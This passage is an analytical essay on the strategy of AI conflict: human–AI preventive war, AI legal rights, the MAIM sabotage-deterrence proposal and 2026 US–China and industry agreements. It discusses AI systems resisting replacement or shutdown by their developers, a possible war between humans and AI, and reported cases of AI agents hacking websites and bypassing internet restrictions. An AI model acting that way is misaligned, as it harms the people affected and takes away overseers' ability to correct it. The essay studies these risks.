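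Countries cannot sell shares in themselves, but B could hand over something now that would keep its value, such as territory, or accept a limit on its growth. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI for this reason. In the two-round example, the cap would only have to keep A's later chance of winning above 0.2, so B could still grow somewhat. If B refused, A might consider sabotaging B's AI projects instead of going to war.

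### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also expects a war between humans and AI systems to be unusually hard to limit. Enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or stop at a river without any formal agreement, because both can see an obvious line and expect the other to respect it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. They work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AI systems might have no civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of their own, and the systems' data centres might be in the middle of human cities.

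Goldstein compares the choice between limited and total war to a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. One of his remedies adapts an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for attacks. A list might match each human city with a group of data centres.

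But the prospect of total war might also discourage anyone from starting one. In the two-round example, A no longer gains by attacking if war does it more than 20 units of damage, instead of 10. This only deters leaders who realise how bad the war would be. Those who expect a short, limited war may start one and then be unable to keep it limited.

### The Chinese bomb

In the early 1960s, the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority and considered a preventive attack on China, which was close to testing its first bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the debate from declassified documents. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Another official recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an anonymous plane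 could destroy the Chinese facilities.

The military chiefs listed options ranging from propaganda to a tactical nuclear strike, though General Curtis LeMay's covering note called overt force unrealistic. In July Kennedy's envoy tried to find out whether the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested and said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with the son of Taiwan's leader but questioned whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the site.

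Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, began studying the likely effects of a Chinese nuclear bomb in 1962. The version of his study that he prepared for wider circulation in October 1963 concluded that a bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's view that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry". In the two-round example, this is like A's chance of winning falling from 0.9 to 0.85. War now would be worth 170 to A, but peace could be worth up to 175.

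In April 1964 Robert Johnson completed a study of a possible US attack on China's nuclear facilities. He thought it would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt the facilities underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan, and other countries would blame the United States for an unprovoked attack. The example assumes that a war settles both rounds, but an attack that only delays a rival is worth much less.

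American analysts also did not know what to bomb. They assumed that China would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was in fact enriching uranium at Lanzhou, a plant they thought was behind schedule. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001), a collection of the documents, includes an Air Force forecast that China might test a bomb in late 1961. In August 1964 the CIA expected no test before the end of the year, but China tested a bomb on 16 October. Destroying Baotou might have done little to stop it. Secrecy can increase the motive for a preventive attack while making the attack less likely to succeed.

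On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test its bomb than to attack without provocation, and he agreed. The title of The Diplomat's article credits Robert Johnson's research for the decision, but Burr and Richelson are more cautious, and could not establish whether the president ever saw the study of an attack. He also had other reasons not to attack, since he faced an election within weeks, wanted to avoid a wider war over Vietnam, and had no Soviet support. China did not launch an onslaught against its neighbours after it got the bomb, and Burr and Richelson think an American strike would have done far more harm than good.

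This case shows that a leading power can tolerate a rival's growth, but the United States expected to remain much stronger than China. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger is unlikely to overtake the leader. Humans might not have that reassurance with AI. As with China, it would be hard to eliminate the threat by attacking, since people could rebuild a data centre and copies of an AI system might survive elsewhere.

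### Avoidance and trade

Goldstein acknowledges that most rivals with opposed aims never go to war. Some keep out of each other's way. AI systems might not care much about land, and Goldstein suggests giving them a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, to make the border clear. If only 10 of each prize of 100 were in dispute, a preventive war would be worth just 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2 to A, and B could easily offer A enough to keep the peace. But an AI with almost any goal could use more energy and computing power, so the two sides might want more of the same things as the AI grew.

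Trade gives each side a reason to want the other to survive. In the original example, peace was worth at most 100 to A and war was worth 110. If A also gained 6 a round from trade, and war would end that trade, peace would be worth up to 112. This assumes A keeps its gains. A much stronger B might demand better terms, or might no longer want anything A could sell.

### Legal rights for AI systems

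In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law now pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is its developer's property. If it shares only 40 percent of the developer's goals, the developer will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by trying to disable or destroy the other. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects its developer to turn it off.

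A human promise not to turn the AI off would not solve the problem either. Humans could break the promise later, and any safety the AI gained would come at their expense. The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. Humans might, for example, supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Courts could enforce ordinary bargains like this, and the prospect of many more would give both sides something to lose by fighting. An AI that owned property could also lose it in court.

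A legislature could repeal these rights too. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade benefits both sides, so it would give humans a reason to keep the arrangement, which a bare promise of safety would not. That answer depends on how much each side gains. They think people might have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every task. Suppose an AI can write 10 reports or carry out 20 inspections in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or carry out 10 inspections. If the AI trades one report for 5 inspections, both gain. The AI gets 5 inspections for a report it wrote in the time it needs for 2, and the person gives 5 inspections for a report that would have taken as long as 10.

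This shows that trade can be worth something to the AI, but not that it is worth more than the land and energy that people use. An AI strong enough to seize those might do better without its trading partners, and it could also ignore the courts. Legal rights are therefore most useful while neither side can easily defeat the other.

The growing side most needs a way to bind itself, since A attacks in the two-round example only because B cannot promise to share the second prize. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. An AI could therefore perhaps make the 120 to 80 split binding without a court. But humans would have to verify the commitment, and Goldstein doubts that they can read an AI's reasoning well enough to do so.

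Trade could also speed up the shift in power, because the computing power that humans supply in Salib and Goldstein's example helps make AI systems stronger. Suppose A's later chance of winning would be 0.3 without trade, so that peace is possible. If trade gives A 4 per round but helps B grow enough to cut that chance to 0.1, peace is worth at most 108 to A, and war is again the better choice. Humanity as a whole might then do better not to trade, but each company selling computing power would profit and, by itself, barely affect the balance of power.

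## The proposal to deter a superintelligence monopoly by threatening sabotage

A state that expects a rival's AI to overtake it could sabotage the AI project instead of going to war. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a plan for keeping the peace based on this idea. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to build superintelligence alone should expect other states to disable the project before it succeeds, and this expectation should deter it from trying.

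Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly every intellectual task. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a state with sole control of it could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a state from building it, whether they expect that state to keep control or lose it.

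### What exists already and what states would have to build

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that much of what a threat of sabotage requires is already in place. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

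A state might start by secretly degrading a rival's training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would show how seriously the state objects and give its rival a chance to stop.

States would still have to agree, or at least make clear to each other, which projects they will not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want inspections, data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people, and restraint in protecting AI projects against sabotage. Such restraint is an odd thing to ask of a government, but the threat of sabotage would not deter a state whose project rivals could not sabotage.

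### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project, with worse to follow if it continues |
| When it must act | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
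| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike | The ability to reach and disable the project |
| What counts as crossing the line | Launching nuclear weapons, which the other side can usually see | Progress inside a computer system, which outsiders may not see |

The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is timing. A nuclear power can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened, because it will still be able to respond. A saboteur who waits for certainty may find that the rival's new AI can block any attack. Mazarr, a researcher at the American organisation RAND and one of the first critics of the plan, therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace. That peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, while MAIM requires both to stay ready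 for one.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and check whether MAIM has each one. They find that it lacks a clear line, visible attacks, a reliable way to tell who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether the ability to retaliate would survive, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology.

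Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They model MAIM on the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aimed at prevention rather than punishment. They add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. But the nuclear reading has some basis in the proposers' own TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which refers both to preemptive sabotage and to projects that "will provoke retaliation".

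Hendrycks and Khoja also say it does not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since the risk of losing the project deters either way. That seems right for the threat as a whole, but not for the early steps of escalation. Those steps are supposed to be warnings, and a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will not learn from it what its rival will tolerate.

### How likely sabotage has to be

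Suppose success is worth 100 to a state that races for superintelligence, being stopped costs it 40, and not racing is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that rivals stop it, racing is worth

100(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 100 − 140*p*.

The state is deterred only if *p* is greater than 100/140, or about 0.71. To stop the project, rivals must detect it, be willing to act, and sabotage it successfully, so *p* is the product of the probabilities of these three things.

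| Chance of each of the three | Chance of being stopped | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | −2 |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 14 |

If the probabilities that rivals notice, that they act, and that their sabotage works are each 90 percent, deterrence barely works. At 85 percent each, it fails. One low probability is also enough to make it fail. If sabotage works only 60 percent of the time, the state will race even if its rivals are certain to notice and act.

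Delaney has since published estimates for a similar chain in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025), a review of the debate. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and, if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

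The first two estimates are the closest match for the chance of being stopped. Both are well below 0.9, and they multiply to 0.42. At a 0.42 chance, the racing state's loss from being stopped would have to be about 138, instead of 40, to deter it. The estimates are one person's guesses, and a government that feared nuclear war might well put its loss that high.

### Whether rivals would notice in time

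Governments can count data centres and track chip sales, but Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that they could judge from this how close a rival is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less money and hardware than the leading American ones. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which are far harder to observe from outside than data centres.

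In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they often find ways to improve a model after training it. Foreign spies would have to judge a model's abilities from a distance.

Spies could also raise false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in ten is a real bid for superintelligence, and that spies flag 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects they would flag 18, and half of those would be harmless.

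False alarms harm the innocent and also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less from holding back if its rivals may attack it anyway. With the other two chances at 0.9, rivals would disable a harmless project about 8 percent of the time. If the owner also loses 40 when this happens, it loses 3.2 on average by holding back, but only about 2.1 by making a real bid. The state would do slightly better to race, even though rivals would still have a 0.73 chance of stopping a real bid.

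Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to war, but they attribute that danger to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other's projects and fear the worst even without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the mistakes. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Ordinary spying might be enough if the first threshold for sabotage were something obvious, such as a huge build-up of computing power, but not if states had to tell one kind of AI research from another.

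If AI systems do the research, rivals may also have less time to notice a recursion. Abecassis reports that some people think one could be over before anyone identified it and responded, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it lasting months to years. If spies have a 30 percent chance of discovering a recursion in any month, they have an 88 percent chance of discovering it within six months but only a 51 percent chance within two. A 51 percent chance is too low for deterrence even if everything else is certain.

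Spreading a project over many sites makes it easier for spies to learn that the project exists but harder for them to locate all of it. If they have a 20 percent chance of finding any particular site, they have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one out of ten. But on average they will find only two, so they probably won't know where most of the project is.

### Whether rivals would dare to act

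Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state racing to build superintelligence can also deter sabotage. In a 2018 policy review, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Public attitudes also favour the racing state, since people regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage.

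Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attitudes change when the danger becomes clear, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also reject the RAND critics' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence.

The proposal's comparison with Iran is less reassuring than it suggests, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1964 the United States decided not to attack China's nuclear facilities, even though China could not strike back at American territory. A government that can expect retaliation at home has more reason to hesitate.

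The three chances also affect each other, which makes deterrence more fragile than it appears from multiplying them. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it, and thinks there is an even chance that the rival's project will lead to this. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, it prevents an expected loss of 45. If it also carries a 20 percent risk of a war in which the state would lose 200, the expected loss from war is 40, so sabotage is worthwhile. But if the chance that sabotage works drops to 75 percent, it prevents an expected loss of only 37.5, which is less than the expected loss from war. The state will then not attempt sabotage, and its rival can work this out in advance.

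A patient rival could also advance in steps too small to justify sabotage, which Abecassis and others call "salami slicing". An AI company might hand over a little more of its research to AI systems each month, without the recursion starting in any particular month. If each of ten steps adds 10 units of expected harm and sabotage would add 40, no single step justifies sabotage, but all ten together do.

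Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to prompt a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is suggestive, but rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. They add that small acts of sabotage can clarify the line if talks fail to. Threats rarely made an opponent back down in Payne's simulated crises, though the models in those simulations had little to gain from backing down.

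Fast progress led by AI systems might make rivals more willing to act, but dangerously so. Arnold describes two governments in a position much like that of Fearon's gunslingers. Each fears that the other is close to a breakthrough and may attack, so neither can safely wait for better evidence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues had warned of the same danger, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their results. Having more potential saboteurs strengthens deterrence. If two rivals each have an independent 61 percent chance of stopping a project, there is an 85 percent chance that at least one will succeed. But adding the second rival also nearly doubles the risk to a harmless project.

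### Whether the sabotage would work

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the policy exercises he has seen, players acting as the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the results of such exercises depend on what their designers assume.

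Quick recovery makes deterrence harder, even if sabotage succeeds just as often. If saved copies reduce the loss from being stopped from 40 to 30, the chance of being stopped must exceed 0.77 to deter, instead of 0.71. Three chances of 0.9 multiply to about 0.73, which meets the old threshold but not the new one.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take so much time and money that the racing state would lose ground. They also think delay alone has some value because it gives the two sides time to negotiate. Delaney adds that a state might not trust its own AI with military decisions if a rival could have tampered with it, and that the rival might create that distrust just by claiming to have tampered with it.

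Spreading a project across several sites protects it more the more sites it can afford to lose. Suppose a saboteur has a 90 percent chance of disabling each of ten sites. The sabotage has a 35 percent chance of succeeding if all ten must be disabled, and a 99 percent chance if seven are enough. Spreading the work helps most when each site can carry on alone, but AI training has usually needed large numbers of chips working closely together. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to depend less on such closely linked chips in the future. AI systems running the project might also move work away from a damaged site more quickly.

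Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, the racing state could protect its AI program by having enough sites, even if it did not hide them. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the assumption that AI development stays concentrated. If a society had instead enhanced its people with genetic changes or implants, a saboteur would have no similar target except the people themselves.

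Better protection of AI projects could make the remaining threats more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. A state that wanted to stop its rival would have to start with severe escalation, because milder steps would no longer work.

### What the racing state stands to gain or lose

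The example assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the plan within days of its publication, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They object, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having rivals sabotage it, since it loses the project either way.

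If holding back costs *c*, the state is deterred only if 100 − 140*p* is less than −*c*, so the chance of being stopped must be greater than

(100 + *c*)/140.

When *c* is 20, this comes to 0.86. When *c* is 40, as the RAND objection implies, it comes to 1, so no threat to the project can deter the state from racing, because a failed attempt would leave it no worse off than not trying.

Saboteurs could respond by threatening more than the project. With *c* at 40 and the chance of being stopped at 0.73, the state is deterred if it would lose at least 92 by being stopped. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from denying the rival its AI to punishing the rival, and he considers punishment much more likely to get out of control.

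Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Sabotage aimed at the riskiest methods could push that state towards safer ones, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a large concession, because a plan that only slows a state determined to race does not really deter it.

A better answer is that a state loses less by holding back if its rival holds back too, because much of the loss comes from the fear that someone else will build superintelligence first. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects. That would bring *c* back towards zero, but only if each side could check that the other was complying.

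Critics also question whether success is worth as much as the proposers think. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Wildeford and Delaney note that rivals might steal a superintelligence soon after its owner had built it, and that nuclear forces could probably survive an attack by one. If success is worth only 50, the chance of being stopped has to exceed 0.56, and three chances of 0.85 are enough. But if success is worth less, rivals also have less to fear, so they may not think stopping the project is worth risking a war.

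Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. How much that lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If some useful measure of ability doubles every year, a six-month lead is an advantage of about 40 percent. If AI-led research makes it double every month, the same lead is a 64-fold advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on something like monthly doubling, while Mazarr relies on something closer to yearly doubling.

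### Resilience or an earlier line

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM Resilient Equilibrium. He believes superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one state complete control. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to watch Chinese progress closely, keep up with it, and protect its own society and AI industry so well that no sudden attack could succeed.

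Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr's plan to disperse and harden AI projects is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires, because it deliberately makes sabotage less likely to work. If the chance of successful sabotage fell from 0.9 to 0.45 and nothing else changed, racing would be worth 49. Mazarr would not see this as a failure, because he wants to remove the motive for attacking and does not mind if both sides keep building. He also has to assume that strong defences would make a rival's success much less frightening. If he is wrong about the small steps, his plan would leave the slower state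 with no good way to stop the faster one. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would lead to panic.

Mazarr's promises also face the usual commitment problem, and he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He thinks neither government yet expects a sudden and decisive defeat. Their expectations could change faster than either side could harden its data centres.

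Abecassis would keep the threat but draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are much easier to see than a recursion, and stopping a project at that stage would leave a wide margin for error. But everyone would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

Setting the red line earlier would make violations easier to detect, but it might make states less willing to act, since the danger would still be distant and the same chips have many harmless uses. A state that bombed a chip factory would have trouble convincing anyone that it had acted in self-defence. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed attaching a threat of attack to an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. Signatories would have to be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even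 in a country that had not signed.

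## The 2026 agreements between rival states and AI companies

An agreement between rivals could make threats of sabotage unnecessary, if both sides kept it. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, and several leading AI companies promised to let outsiders examine their work. None of these promises limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### What an agreement between unequal rivals needs

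The earlier cases suggest four tests for an agreement. It must give the rivals shared information, so that they do not misjudge each other's strength or mistake an accident for an attack. It must include checks on compliance, because neither rival can rely on the other's promises. A rival must lose something by breaking the agreement. And a rival that falls behind must be compensated, because otherwise it may do better without the agreement.

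Suppose A leads B in a contest over AI worth 100. If they race, accidents and wasted effort destroy 20, leaving 50 for A and 30 for B. If both slow down, they keep the whole 100, but A's lead may become permanent, giving A 75 and B 25. B would then rather race. A can change B's mind by giving it something worth more than 5, such as chips or a share in new medicines, and A still gains as long as it gives up less than 25.

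Say they settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. Either could gain another 20 by secretly carrying on at full speed. If the other side notices, they go back to racing and the cheat ends up with 10 less than the agreement gave it. When the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth

20(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 20 − 30*d*,

so inspectors have to catch more than two cheats in three. If a cheat also pays a penalty of 30, catching one in three is enough. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak inspections, but no penalty deters a cheat who is certain to escape notice.

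### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026, after President Trump visited China, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They held the first one in September during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and President Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The American list is in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

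| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention |
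| Military crisis communication | No mention | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum as soon as possible |

The disagreement over the name probably matters little, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. The two texts match on the main points, and neither includes limits, inspections or penalties.

The agreements also leave "incident" undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be to use the channel or what notice each side would give. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call. Two months after the summit, neither government had said publicly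 who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Such a channel is needed. OpenAI has admitted that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems the same way, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not an attack.

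A call alone would not prove that a break-in was an accident, since a deliberate attacker could also claim one, as in Payne's simulated crises. The caller would be more convincing if it also handed over records that an attacker would want to hide. Suppose half of such break-ins are accidents, and that the responsible government would supply full records after 90 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of attacks. A government that received the records could then estimate the chance of an accident at about 82 percent. The September texts do not require either side to supply such records.

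The US-China military hotline is a discouraging precedent. Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards. A government that treats answering the phone as a favour may stop answering in a crisis, when both sides most need to talk. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

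It is less clear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. In a speech that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that both governments had confirmed the next dialogue for the 27th, but that confirmation does not show that the meeting happened.

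### An unwritten promise about military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He gave two versions of the promise. In one, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The other would only stop AI from acting alone in "major military actions", leaving it free to act alone in minor ones.

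No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is broader and vaguer. In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's dangers and make sure AI always stays under human control, but he does not mention weapons.

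TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with good will, because the same drone can wait for an officer's approval or act without it, depending on a software setting that its owner could change hours after an inspection. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds also satisfies the agreement's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

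### What the AI companies promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed about pacing and pledged to match only Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

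A letter in July had almost the same title, "Pacing the Frontier". A letter like this can show readers who fear being alone in supporting a slowdown how many others would support it too, but it doesn't give anyone the right to inspect a rival's laboratory.

Embedded evaluators could give rivals more shared information. Critics of deterrence by sabotage doubted that foreign spies could tell when AI systems had taken over a company's research, but someone working inside the company might well notice. The benefit for rivals depends on what the evaluators are allowed to pass on. Rivals learn nothing if evaluators report only to their host companies, but reporting everything would give away trade secrets. The conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed for AI systems suggests that evaluators could publish answers to a few agreed questions and keep the rest confidential.

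Altman pledged to take the easiest step, letting evaluators in, which does not slow a company down. Coordinated pacing would slow companies down, and rivals who agree to hold back products also risk breaking competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission.

By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause training and much other use of its most capable models after an AI agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). So a leading company will sometimes accept delay. But OpenAI chose when to stop and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and no rival had to stop with it.

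On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump also promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Even with the new office, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

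An auditor can usefully check whether a company follows its own rules, but a company could pass every audit while racing as fast as it can, because the accord doesn't limit how fast companies go. A company that broke its word would lose some of its reputation and perhaps some favour with the White House. The accord does not compensate a company that slows down and loses customers to one that doesn't.

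### Slowing down, staying ahead and catching up

Supporters of coordinated pacing think that companies and countries are developing AI faster than they can make it safe, and that none of them can risk slowing down alone. Some go further, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress quoted by VOA, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Others gave priority to America's lead in AI. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the promise about military AI.

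In his essay, Amodei tries to combine pacing with an American lead. The two are compatible for a while, since a country six months ahead can use some of those months for safety. Once it has used them, it has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead, unless its rival slows down too. It can try to force the rival to slow down by cutting off its chips, but then it has less to offer in return for an agreement.

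Washington has so far relied mainly on restrictions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department limited remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the argument over chips as unresolved. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent says it has ordered few because it is trying to build its own chips. Access to such chips may therefore be worth little as compensation.

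China objects that pacing would protect American dominance. The example with A and B shows why this fear is reasonable, since B gets 30 from racing and only 25 from an agreement that freezes A's lead. But the objection depends on how dangerous the race is. If racing would destroy 40 instead of 20, leaving 40 for A and 20 for B, then B does better with the agreement's 25 even if A concedes nothing. So if the Chinese government became more afraid of losing control of AI, it could accept terms that it would now call unfair. Evidence about the danger, if both sides trusted it, might help an agreement as much as a concession on chips would.

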